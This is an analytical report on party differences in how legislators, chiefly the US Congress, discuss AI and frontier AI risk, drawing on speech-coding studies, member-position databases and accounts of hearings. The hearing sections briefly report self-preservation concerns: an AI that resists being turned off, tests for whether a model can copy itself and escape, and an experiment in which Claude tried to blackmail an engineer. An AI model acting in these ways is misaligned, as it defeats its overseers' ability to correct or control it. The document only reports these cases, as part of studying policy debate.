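To check the model's labels, the lead human coder read 538 speeches. The model's labels for whether a speech was about AI and work matched the coder's in 97.8% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.947. For the frames, the researchers reported F1 scores of 0.893 for diagnoses and 0.878 for responses. F1 also has a maximum of 1, and it falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones.

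A second person coded 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen because they were difficult. Agreement on relevance fell to 85.8% and kappa to 0.679, while the F1 scores for the frames stayed fairly high, at 0.891 and 0.828. The labels are accurate enough to detect large differences between groups of parties, but a gap of a few points could come from labelling errors.

#### Similar attention, different diagnoses

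Parliaments talked about AI more each year, but it remained a small subject. The share of speeches that mentioned AI or automation rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. Among those speeches, the share about work rose from 18% to 34%.

Chueri and Törnberg compared how much seven party families, such as conservatives, greens and social democrats, talked about AI and work, after adjusting for country and year. The differences were small. Liberal parties talked about it most, and greens and the radical left least, but the estimates overlapped so much that no family clearly stood out.

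Parties differed much more in their diagnoses. Among speeches with a clear diagnosis, roughly nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to workers, and fewer than one in three described an opportunity. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity in about 80% to 86% of such speeches and threat in around a third. Greens mentioned threat more often than opportunity, while social democrats mentioned each about equally often. The shares can add up to more than 100% because one speech can contain both diagnoses.

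Speakers who saw a threat mostly asked for regulation, and those who saw an opportunity overwhelmingly asked for investment and adoption. Across the whole collection, enablement and investment made up 55.2% of the proposed responses, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation 2.3%. Parties on the left and right mentioned training at similar rates, perhaps because it suits both those who want to speed AI up and those who want to protect workers from it.

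This resembles the shared-issue prediction that parties give a subject similar attention but describe it differently. The study also offers some support for the out-party prediction. After adjusting for party family, country and year, Chueri and Törnberg found that parties in government were more likely to describe AI as an opportunity and favour enablement, while opposition parties were more likely to describe it as a threat and favour regulation. The effect was smaller than the differences between party families, and the researchers do not claim that entering government caused it.

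#### What it says about Democrats and Republicans

The article gives no separate results for the two American parties, and its main text doesn't say which party families they belong to. The omission matters a great deal for Democrats but hardly at all for Republicans, because the conservative and radical-right families have similar results. The researchers may have counted Democrats as social democrats, who are divided between threat and opportunity, or as liberals, who mostly describe opportunity.

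The United States as a whole leaned strongly towards opportunity, as did Canada, Taiwan and Germany. A national figure can't show whether the two parties agreed. If one party gave most of the speeches on AI and work, its language would dominate the national result.

Even a full breakdown would provide little evidence about frontier AI risk. Job losses and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what speakers described as threats, followed by control of workers at 19.5%. Another 14.8% concerned falling behind in the AI economy, which is a fear of having too little AI. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control were not among the main topics, as one would expect in speeches about work. A legislator could think AI is wonderful for productivity and still worry that it might help someone build a biological weapon, but this study would record only the first opinion.

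### How well hearing questions reveal party

The study of hearing questions by Rudra and colleagues covers only the United States, but it includes every subject that committees discuss. They trained a language model, BERT, on questions labelled by party and then used it to predict the party behind questions it had not seen. It was right 59% of the time, compared with about 52% for always guessing the party that asked more questions.

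For a rough comparison, *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) describes a phrase-based model that identified the speaker's party in 64% of floor speeches from 2005 to 2008. Members may sound less partisan in hearings, or their questions may contain fewer clues to party because they are shorter than speeches. The two figures come from different methods and years, so they can't show which explanation is right.

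Before testing the model, Rudra and colleagues removed speakers' names from the transcripts. When they left the names in, accuracy rose to 92% because the model could recognise the politicians. Measures of style, such as punctuation, sentence length and emotional tone, gave only 53.8% accuracy against a baseline of 51.5%, so most of the party signal was in what members said. Witnesses' answers revealed less about the questioner's party than the questions did, with 54.7% accuracy against a baseline of 51.6%.

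They also gave 10,000 question-and-answer pairs to five general language models with no special training. They write that these models did not beat the baseline, but their detailed results show that four of the five beat it by about 2 to 4 points on questions alone. Either way, a chatbot's unaided guess about a member's party would be a poor basis for research.

#### Differences between committees

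Party was much easier to identify in some committees than in others. The baseline also varied, so improvement over the baseline is a better measure than accuracy.

| Committee | Accuracy | Baseline | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' Affairs (both chambers) | 61.0% | 50.3% | +10.7 |
| House Energy and Commerce | 64.5% | 54.8% | +9.7 |
| House Foreign Affairs | 60.0% | 50.8% | +9.2 |
| House Financial Services | 65.4% | 56.4% | +9.0 |
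| House Armed Services | 59.3% | 51.2% | +8.1 |
| Judiciary (both chambers) | 62.5% | 55.2% | +7.3 |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | 67.1% | 64.0% | +3.1 |
| House Oversight and Government Reform | 72.5% | 70.2% | +2.3 |
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | 61.0% | 60.5% | +0.4 |
| House Ways and Means | 64.7% | 66.5% | −1.8 |

Accuracy was highest for House Oversight, mostly because Republicans asked 70% of the questions in the test. Although the committee is famous for partisan fights, the wording of a question gave little indication of which party had asked it. Rudra and colleagues suggest that both parties use the same aggressive style there and differ mainly in whom they attack.

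They offer a different explanation for Veterans' Affairs and Armed Services. Both parties want to support veterans and defend the country, so members distinguish themselves by how they describe the problem and whom they blame. If this explanation is right, AI could follow the same pattern, since the parties also share goals on frontier AI risk. But the explanation came after the results, and the table may simply reflect the committees' different subjects.

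House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce both handle technology policy, but they are near opposite ends of the table. A study that drew its AI hearings mainly from one committee could therefore reach a different conclusion from a study that used the other.

#### Differences between types of hearing

The model's gain over the baseline also varied by type of hearing. It was 6.9 points in general hearings, 3.2 in oversight hearings, where members examine the work of government agencies, and 2.3 in field hearings, which committees hold outside Washington. It was 0.7 in nomination hearings and only 0.1 in authorisation hearings, which deal with the legal basis for programmes. Detailed legislative work may leave less room for party messages.

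Rudra and colleagues also compared unified government, when one party holds the presidency and both chambers, with divided government. In general hearings, the model's gain over the baseline was 7.4 points under divided government and 1.3 under unified government. This pattern implies that party should have been easier to detect in the AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 than in those of 2025 and 2026, but the results for individual committees are too erratic to support a firm prediction. In House Foreign Affairs under unified government, for example, the model was 10 points worse than the baseline, which suggests it had learned patterns that did not hold up in the test.

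The researchers then used the model to predict whether the questioner belonged to the chamber's majority or minority. Overall it scored 58.9%, below the baseline of 61.5%, but it beat the baseline by 12 points in hearings on nominations under unified government. These results give little support to the idea that minority members speak distinctively on every subject. They don't directly test the out-party prediction, which also depends on who holds the presidency.

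These results come from transcripts available in April 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a regular subject in Congress. They show that the parties often question witnesses in different terms, and that the size of the difference depends on the committee and the type of hearing. Testing whether the same is true of questions about frontier AI would require transcripts of newer hearings.

### The AI hearings of 2023

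In an early comparison of the parties' language on AI, the industry group Chamber of Progress used an AI model to sort what members said in 28 hearings in 2023 into topics (*Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers*, 2023). It reported that Republicans were "far more likely" to mention China and American competitiveness, while Democrats were more likely to mention discrimination, misinformation and labour.

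Chamber of Progress calls itself a centre-left coalition of the technology industry. It has corporate partners but says they have no vote or veto over its positions. It also reported that Congress began the year discussing a new federal agency for AI and ended it focused on specific harms in particular sectors. Many technology companies would welcome that change, so independent confirmation would be useful.

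The announcement gives no percentages, so "far more likely" could mean that Republicans mentioned China in 40% of their remarks and Democrats in 10%, or that the figures were 4% and 1%. It also doesn't report whether a few members accounted for most of the mentions, or how often the model misclassified remarks.

Party control could also explain part of the result. If the Republican-led House committees held more hearings on competition with China than the Democratic-led Senate committees, Republicans would have had more occasions to talk about it even if members of both parties responded to each hearing in the same way. It would be fairer to compare Republicans with Democrats within the same hearing and then average the differences across hearings.

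The analysis is still useful because the contrast it reports between the parties fits the survey finding that Republican voters care more than Democratic voters about American leadership in AI. But the announcement can't show which party had the higher risk share in 2023, because neither party's list of concerns includes weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or extinction.

### The missing count of existential risk language

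No one appears to have published a count, by party, of how often members mention superintelligence or human extinction from AI in the Congressional Record. The closest work assesses individual members' views and doesn't measure how much of each party's speech concerns these dangers. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses language models to score each member's concern about existential risk from public statements. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* is a journalist's record of members' views.

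Cost is probably not the main obstacle. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker used the language model Claude to rate the ideology of bills and of speeches in the Congressional Record for about $30. The ratings matched established measures of ideology well and could predict a speaker's party. But judging whether a speech describes frontier AI risk is a different task, and most of the money would go to paying people to check the results.

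To fill the gap, a researcher would start with every floor speech in both chambers since January 2023, including those that never mention AI, because they are needed to calculate the share of attention AI receives. The researcher would also need to label separately any text that members inserted without speaking it. Gentzkow and colleagues leave out the section of the Congressional Record that prints text inserted by House members, but a written warning about superintelligence may still show what a member wants voters to read.

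Hearings would need a separate count. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains records of 32,697 hearings from January 1997 to January 2024, with transcripts for nearly all of them. It lists the members who spoke at a hearing and how many times each spoke. It only partly covers the first year of the current AI debate, because few 2023 transcripts from the House Energy and Commerce Committee were available when the data were collected. Counting more recent hearings would require using recordings or unofficial transcripts and then checking a sample against the official transcripts as they appear.

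A search for "existential" would also return speeches about climate change, debt and China, which members describe as existential threats too, and it could miss a speech that warns of machines "we can no longer switch off" without using any technical term. A broad search followed by careful reading, as in the study of 33 parliaments, would find more of the relevant speeches. The people or models doing the reading would have to distinguish members who warn of extinction from those who mention it only to call it science fiction, and both from those who fear that China will build superintelligence first. Because BERT could easily identify party from names, the researcher should hide names and party references from whoever assigns the labels.

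Few speeches from either party would mention extinction. If AI came up in 1.7% of speeches, as it did across the 33 parliaments in early 2026, a party that gave 10,000 speeches would mention AI in 170 of them. If one in 20 of those mentioned extinction, the party's total would be eight or nine, and a single member could double it. The study should therefore publish the number of members behind each figure, show the result without the most frequent speaker, and report results both with independents counted as Democrats and with them counted separately. It should also shuffle the party labels among members many times to see how often a gap of the same size appears by chance.

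A test of the out-party prediction should also report results separately for members who served in both the 118th and 119th Congresses. Otherwise, a change in who was elected could look like a change in how the parties talk.

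## What sorting members by position shows

Counting speeches gives the most weight to the members who speak most. Two projects in 2026 instead tried to sort every member of Congress by their views on AI, so that each member counted equally. Their results seem to conflict. One found no obvious party split in how seriously members take AGI, while the other found that views on AI now largely follow party lines.

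The first is *What Washington Says About AGI*, which the LessWrong user zroe1 published on 16 January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model with web search, collected members' public statements. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on awareness of AGI, concern about existential risk and focus on China. zroe1 plotted these scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress.

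In June 2026, Anusha Mathur, an editor at NOTUS, gathered statements and bills and sorted members of Congress by hand into three groups based on their positions. She emailed all of them to ask whether they agreed with their label.

| | *What Washington Says About AGI* | NOTUS |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | Claude collected statements and GPT-4o scored them | Anusha Mathur, with corrections from members' offices |
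| Scale | Separate scores for AGI awareness, existential-risk concern and focus on China | One label: critical, mixed or positive |
| Coverage | Every member except 151 without substantial quotes on AI | 256 members |
| Finding | No obvious party split on awareness; most of the most worried are Democrats; both parties focus on China | Nearly 70% of Republicans positive; nearly 60% of Democrats critical |

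Mathur's party counts of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents add up to 255, one short of her total. A single member would change either party's percentage by less than a point.

### Taking AGI seriously and fearing it

The LessWrong post names 21 members who take AGI seriously, or are "AGI-pilled": ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders. The Democrats and Republicans differ in what worries them. According to zroe1's labels, nine of the ten Democrats are at least somewhat concerned about safety. The exception is Senator Elissa Slotkin, who mostly fears losing a race to China. Only four of the ten Republicans are labeled as concerned about safety, and one of those labels, Dan Crenshaw's, is a "maybe". The other six talk mainly or only about winning the race. Nancy Mace, for example, said that if America falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison."

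A gap of nine to four is suggestive, but the numbers are small. If party had no connection with concern about safety, a gap at least that large would occur about 6% of the time. The list may also have missed people. It omits Republican Dusty Johnson, who said at a June 2025 hearing that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many committee members, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Democrat Jill Tokuda, who asked the same witness about losing control of superintelligence, is on the list, although zroe1 warns that her label rests on very few statements.

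The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to focus on China alone. On the China score, members got 0 if they never mentioned China or thought it irrelevant, 50 if they treated it as one reason among several, and 100 if it was their only motive. By definition, a member who scored 100 could not also be motivated by fear of human extinction. The China and existential-risk scores are therefore not independent, and a party difference on one will partly reappear on the other.

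### What "critical" means

Mathur usually labelled members critical if they had sponsored a bill for more AI safeguards or made a sceptical statement, and positive if they had argued for deregulation to advance AI. These labels put opinions of the technology and of regulation on one scale, although a member can admire AI and still want the government to test it.

Republicans who are optimistic about AI often also want little government involvement in it. Representative Tom McClintock told Mathur that AI could bring a "quantum leap" in quality of life and that the less government was involved, the better. But Republicans say similar things about many industries, so some of the split Mathur found may be the parties' ordinary disagreement about regulation.

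Her Democratic interviewees mostly worried about harms outside frontier AI risk. Chellie Pingree talked about constituents losing their jobs. Greg Landsman raised concentrated wealth, the cost of data centres and chatbots that say dangerous things to children. Nearly 60% of 134 Democrats is about 80 people, while zroe1 named only nine Democrats who both took AGI seriously and showed some concern about safety. The projects were five months apart and set different thresholds, but it is unlikely that most of Mathur's critical Democrats were thinking mainly about extinction.

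The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because Republicans can be as aware of AGI as Democrats but less afraid of it and more favourable to the industry. Eric Burlison, whom zroe1's list records as a Republican who worries only about China, fits that description. At a House roundtable in April 2026, he compared one company's use of AI in its factories to *Star Trek*. Neither party's average would reveal a member like Eli Crane, another Republican, who asked at the same event whether the AI race meant "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on the website of Representative Dave Min.

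The label "Democrat" also covers members who want very different things. In June 2026 the Miami Herald reported that the party was dividing over whether to compromise with Republicans or pursue sweeping regulation. Even a member's support for a drastic measure may not show their views on frontier models. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez leads a House bill to halt the building of data centres, yet her chief of staff declined to comment on Sanders's idea of halting AI technology itself, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Ro Khanna changed his earlier position and backed a pause on data centres in three states, but he did not directly address Sanders's plan either.

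### The Democrats who objected

Mathur's first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group. After she emailed the offices, their communications staff called and wrote, mostly to say that "critical" was too simple and that the member wanted both innovation and protection. She moved the dozen to "mixed". If the number of Democrats she counted stayed the same, that lowered the critical share of Democrats from about 69% to about 60%.

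Min was one of them. At the April roundtable he had said that unless Congress dealt with AI's challenges, "I fear that we're going to have a revolution on our hands." His reply to Mathur praised "tremendous innovation" before mentioning safety and jobs. The two statements are consistent, since he asked for a proactive response in both. His office had also posted the article that quoted the stronger one, so he wasn't hiding it. He seems to have been comfortable sounding alarmed about AI but not with a label that made him sound opposed to it.

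Some offices may have been correcting a crude label, and others may have been protecting a reputation. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told Mathur that AI money in the election affects members of Congress, and some Democrats also worry about China. Mathur could not tell these motives apart, but the objections came almost entirely from one side. Only one Democrat objected to "positive", and the only Republican request for a change came from an aide who said their boss was very positive, not mixed.

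The corrections also depended on which members responded. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, together fewer than one in ten members of Congress. A Democrat who was equally uncomfortable but whose office ignored the email would still be in the critical group.

### Members who left too little to sort

Mathur sorted slightly less than half of the 535 voting members of Congress. Republicans hold about 270 seats and Democrats about 260. The Republicans confirmed as positive are only about 30% of all Republicans in Congress, and the Democrats confirmed as critical are about 30% of all Democrats. The true shares could be close to Mathur's figures if the unsorted members resemble the sorted ones. They probably don't resemble them exactly, because members with strong opinions on AI are more likely to have written a bill or given an interview about it.

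The LessWrong study had material on many more people, but it still left out the 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, for whom Claude found no substantial quotes. These members might be indifferent or cautious, or the search might have missed their statements. Scoring them zero would have treated all three cases as a lack of concern, so zroe1 was right to leave them off the plots. But leaving them off would make a party look more engaged than it is if its silent members are mostly indifferent.

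### How noisy the model scores are

A language model can score the same evidence differently on each run, so zroe1 averaged GPT-4o's possible scores, weighted by their probability. If the model was equally likely to answer 90 or 30, the recorded score was 60. Averaging makes the result more stable, but that 60 looks like moderate worry when the model's likely answers were strong worry and very little.

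Averaging also does not correct a consistent error, such as reading "existential threat" as a reference to extinction whenever a member means economic decline. zroe1 spot-checked some scores, found them reasonable and checked every quote in the post. But zroe1 did not report how often the scores matched a human coder's, which Chueri and Törnberg did report for the parliamentary speeches they studied. A reader suggested having other copies of the model verify the work, and zroe1 agreed that this would be a good idea.

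The same caution applies to a pattern zroe1 thought might be real, in which moderates looked less worried about existential risk than members at either end of the ideological range. Another reader pointed out that Congress has few moderates. If it had 200 members at each end and 50 in the middle, and 10% of each group were worried, the plot would show 20 worried members at each end and only five in the middle, even though moderates were just as likely to be worried. zroe1 accepted that this could explain the pattern.

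### Bills as evidence of attitude

Members can sponsor the same bill for different reasons, so sponsorship is not necessarily firmer evidence of their views than a quote, even though they put their names to the bill. Mathur gave sponsorship of the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal a presidential order on national AI policy, as one example of a sign that a member is critical. AIP's *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026) lists five Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans. A Democrat might cosponsor it out of fear of AI, support for state rules or opposition to Donald Trump.

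Republican John Thune's 2023 AI bill is just as hard to classify. He told the Senate that it would strengthen American leadership in AI and create safety guardrails for the riskiest uses (Office of Sen. John Thune, 2023). The guardrails alone could make him a critic under Mathur's rule, though the rest of the bill promotes AI. Heonuk Ha studied AI bills in Congress and found Democrats more active and more positive in promoting AI, nearly the reverse of Mathur's result, according to the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025). Ha examined earlier legislation, and a party that writes many bills to fund and spread AI will appear to favour it even if its members also want limits.

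### A third database

Nobody seems to have repeated either project, but OpenPolicy AI, a website by Juhyun Nam and Grady McCarter, ranks senators differently. It scores them on how well their records fit five AI principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Claude classifies their votes, bills and statements, and a fixed formula turns the classifications into a percentage. Safety is one of the principles, but the site's *Our Scoring Formula* also includes rural access to technology and help for small businesses.

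In the May 2026 version of OpenPolicy AI's *All Politicians*, Democrats' scores average about 75% and Republicans' about 67%. Senators' scores differ far more within each party than the party averages do. Thune and Democrat Maggie Hassan both have 100%, while Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Tammy Baldwin both have 30%. Thirty-four senators have exactly 80%, including Republican Lindsey Graham and Sanders, the Senate's best-known advocate of an AI pause. The scores are therefore of little use for measuring fear of AI.

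So many identical scores suggest that the formula often relies on little evidence, as in the entry for one Democratic senator. OpenPolicy AI's *Christopher Murphy* reports 13 pieces of evidence but lists only four cosponsored bills and one vote, because each item counts once for every principle it touches. One of the bills mainly restricts children's use of social media. The vote, on a 2025 amendment about AI, is misdated 2001, which matters because the formula gives older evidence less weight.

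Murphy scores 50% on both safety and accountability even though none of the five items counts towards either, apparently because the formula fills gaps with a middle value. His overall score of 75% is therefore not evidence of his views on AI safety. zroe1's models, which searched for quotes, classified him as taking AGI seriously and somewhat concerned about safety.

### Statements and beliefs

All three projects rely on what members do in public. A LessWrong reader who works in policy warned that politicians may express concern about a danger and still vote against every bill on it, because any bill has flaws they can use as an excuse. Members also have reasons to sound more worried than they are. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* reports that candidates see a political opportunity in AI and have built campaigns on it.

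Members and their staff now use AI to write speeches and news releases and to prepare questions for hearings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). A language model that scores members on their phrasing may therefore be scoring phrases that another language model generated. Staff have long written for politicians, though, and a member who delivers a speech is still responsible for it.

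Surveys of congressional aides are one way to look beyond public positions. In a CNCT Capitol Pulse poll, 57.5% of Republican aides and 57% of Democratic aides wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state AI rules, according to HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*. The two groups nearly matched on a question that divides the members they work for. However, the report gives no sample size, the word "reasonable" makes the option easy to choose, and aides don't vote on bills.

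Politicians' answers to the same questions would be easier to compare than whatever each one happened to say. Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards, planned to send candidates a questionnaire on transparency, children and jobs, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). But the group has ties to political committees that can spend heavily on elections, so candidates have a reason to give the answers it wants.

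### Whether the split is new

In 2024, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 AI recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told Mathur that cooperation had since "ground to a halt", and blamed Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term. His account fits Lee's argument that a president's position pushes the parties apart, although it comes from a member of the opposing party.

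Earlier evidence from outside Congress also suggests that the parties had been getting closer. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023 and finds some sign that the gap between the parties was shrinking, with most Republican local officials in favour of regulation by 2023.

All three databases date from the first half of 2026, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers. Some of the evidence is older (OpenPolicy AI counts a bill that Murphy cosponsored in July 2024), but none of the databases rates a member's earlier and later positions separately. They therefore can't show whether Democrats became more critical after losing power. Rating statements from 2023 separately would help, as long as the coders didn't know which year each statement came from. The databases also predate the cyber incidents of summer 2026,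 after which members of both parties floated new proposals (LaCasse 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). A member with no recorded position in January may well have had one by September.

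## What members say in hearings and on the floor

Labels such as "critical" and "positive" leave out much of what members say about AI. This section looks more closely at five occasions between May 2023 and April 2026: a series of Senate Judiciary hearings, a House hearing about China, a floor speech by Bernie Sanders, a House roundtable, and a Senate hearing about practical uses of AI. At most of them, members of both parties described frightening possibilities. They disagreed more about what to do, though not always along party lines.

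### Licences and lawsuits

On 16 May 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened the first Judiciary hearing by playing remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in an imitation of his voice, which AI software had cloned from his floor speeches. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer; and Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticises current AI.

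The May volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), includes an exchange about extinction. Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman may have had in mind the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's "biggest nightmare". Altman answered about jobs. Marcus told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". A word search for existential risk would find Blumenthal's question, even though he was asking about unemployment.

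Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, wondered whether AI would resemble the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or the atom bomb. His questions focused on more immediate dangers, such as whether campaigns or foreign governments could use language models to predict and manipulate voters, and whether companies could use personal data to capture people's attention.

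The bluntest call for regulation came from another Republican, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission, and he wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI companies. Altman and Marcus agreed. IBM's Montgomery preferred to rely on existing regulators, and Graham told her he didn't understand how anyone could say that about "the most transformative technology maybe ever".

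John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, that they may rush to regulate it anyway and damage it, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology, on purpose or by accident, to kill everyone. He then demanded specific rules. Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines, and Kennedy said he wasn't sure he agreed. Altman suggested licences, outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape.

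Some Democrats also had doubts. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii said she couldn't imagine a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast tool. Altman said he wanted licences mainly for future systems closer to AGI, and she agreed because the possible harms would be major by then. Cory Booker of New Jersey pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars and asked for something similar for AI. The law firm Pillsbury lists Graham and the Democrats Booker, Richard Durbin and Peter Welch as supporters of a federal AI agency at the hearing.

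Much of the hearing had little to do with frontier AI risk. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of Garth Brooks and wanted to know how OpenAI would pay artists. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had received a fake polling place address from ChatGPT. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked whether companies were neglecting languages other than English.

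#### Ten weeks later

The witnesses at the second hearing, on 25 July, were Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The July volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) records that Blumenthal spoke directly of extinction. He described a system that resists being turned off, viruses that could cause a pandemic, and an AI that starts a nuclear response to an attack that never happened. He wanted an agency to license high-risk development and fund research into countermeasures, and he wanted outsiders to test and audit the models.

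Hawley spoke next. His "true nightmare" was a few corporations controlling AI and behaving like governments, and he didn't mention extinction. His main remedy was the right to sue, since legal rights mean little to people who "can't get into court to enforce them". According to his office's summary, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he questioned the witnesses about Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, supply chains and AI jobs moving abroad.

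Blumenthal and Hawley were allies on the subject and had just introduced a bill together that would let people sue AI companies. Blumenthal wanted an agency as well as lawsuits, and Hawley did not reject an agency in his opening statement. They differed mostly in what they thought could go wrong, which for Blumenthal was people losing control of a machine and for Hawley was people losing power to the machine's owners. Hawley sounded just as alarmed, but only Blumenthal's statement would clearly count towards the risk share.

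Even Blumenthal sometimes led with risks other than extinction. His office's summary, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, put his questions about election security first.

### What industry and senators took for granted

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), the most detailed study of the Judiciary hearings, describes less conflict between senators and companies than these exchanges suggest. It analyses about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings in 2023 and 2024, which covered general rules, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders.

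Leach first recorded each witness's employer and the interest they represented. She then marked passages of one to six lines, usually about three, and grouped them into themes. As she read, she wrote notes on what understandings of AI the participants shared. She used theories about how powerful groups influence what people believe is in their own interest, so she was looking for industry influence from the start. She doesn't report how often each theme came up or whether anyone else checked her coding.

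She found three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators took up:

- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** Altman hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, and admitted that current systems could not. Blumenthal later listed both among AI's productive uses without that caveat.
- **AI is inevitable.** William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Booker had used the same image. Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."
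- **American AI carries American values.** Leach calls this AI nationalism. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, contrasted China's insistence on Communist Party values with AI that supports open markets and democracy.

Leach argues that these beliefs protect the industry by making present harms seem acceptable in exchange for future cures, attempts to limit AI seem futile, and criticism of American companies seem unpatriotic.

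#### Who testified

Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her list has 21 witnesses. She labels eight only as technology industry. Another five combine industry with academic or ethics work, or used to work for a technology company. The remaining eight include academics, media executives and a state election official.

Industry was therefore the largest group, but her description of the witnesses as "overwhelmingly" from industry depends on how she classifies people like Bengio. She lists him under both academia and industry. Few technology companies would have chosen him as their spokesman, because, as she notes, he signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

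#### The senators in context

Leach writes that senators shared the industry's outlook, but all five senators she quotes are Democrats: Blumenthal, Durbin, Booker, Klobuchar and Coons. She did not set out to compare the parties, and Democrats chaired the hearings.

Several of the quotes also mean something different in context. Leach quotes Durbin on AI's "enormous" potential, but Durbin called the danger "profound, as well" a few sentences later. Booker said it would be unacceptable for Congress to do nothing before he said that nobody could put the genie back, and he then asked Marcus how to set up an agency. Klobuchar was calling for guardrails when she spoke of an "American way of putting things in place", and she didn't want the United States to leave the rules to other countries.

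Blumenthal ruled out a pause on AI, but at the same hearing he proposed licences for high-risk development. An agency that can refuse a licence can stop a company from building a model, so Leach goes too far when she writes that he was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit its developers' power. He believed that AI was coming whatever anyone did, and he treated this as a reason to regulate it quickly.

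The Republicans at these hearings were no closer to the industry's view than the Democrats. Blackburn listed benefits for health care, logistics and finance, much as the Democrats did. But Hawley rejected inevitability more clearly than Booker or Blumenthal. He said nobody knew what kind of technology AI would become because the answer "has not yet been written", and he left that answer to Congress and the American people. In July he was confident that AI would be good for the biggest companies, but much less confident that it would be good for everyone else. Many people in the room shared the assumptions described by Leach's three beliefs, but those beliefs don't divide Republicans from Democrats.

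### Racing China, and where it leads

In June 2025 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The title implies a race, and many members talked about winning it. The witnesses were Jack Clark of Anthropic, the defence strategist Thomas Mahnken, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who warned about superintelligence in his written testimony.

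Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, was working on a bill to require AGI to follow human values and obey the laws that apply to people. Transformer reports that he said AI from either country "should not be released until we know it's safe". Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked Beall whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems. She then asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with.

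Republicans raised similar dangers. Neal Dunn of Florida asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark said testing helped find such behaviour, and Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt much better. Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about AI systems that would soon do their own research and development. He also asked which red line China must not be allowed to cross, and Beall named the automation of AI research.

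Dusty Johnson of South Dakota said that anyone who felt no urgency was "not paying attention", but he also worried that safety would slow the United States down. Clark compared safety measures to airbags and seat belts, which he said helped carmakers sell more cars. Mahnken answered that overemphasizing safety could slow the country down.

The parties differed more in what they proposed. In Transformer's account, the calls for limits came from Democrats. Besides Krishnamoorthi's bill, Ro Khanna of California raised outside verification of safety standards, and Seth Moulton of Massachusetts proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to restrict the most extreme uses. Dunn, Johnson and Moran described or asked about the danger without proposing a rule for American companies. But the newsletter chose these short excerpts because they were striking, so the pattern may not hold for the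 whole hearing.

Members of both parties also frame AI as a race with China. At the same hearing, Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower that sets the rules for everyone else. Members differ in the conclusions they draw from China's efforts.

| Member | Party | Occasion | What the member says about China | What should follow |
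|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey Graham | Republican | May 2023 | China is developing AI too | Any world body has to deal with China |
| Chris Coons | Democrat | May 2023 | China builds Communist Party values into AI | Promote AI that supports democracy, and regulate it |
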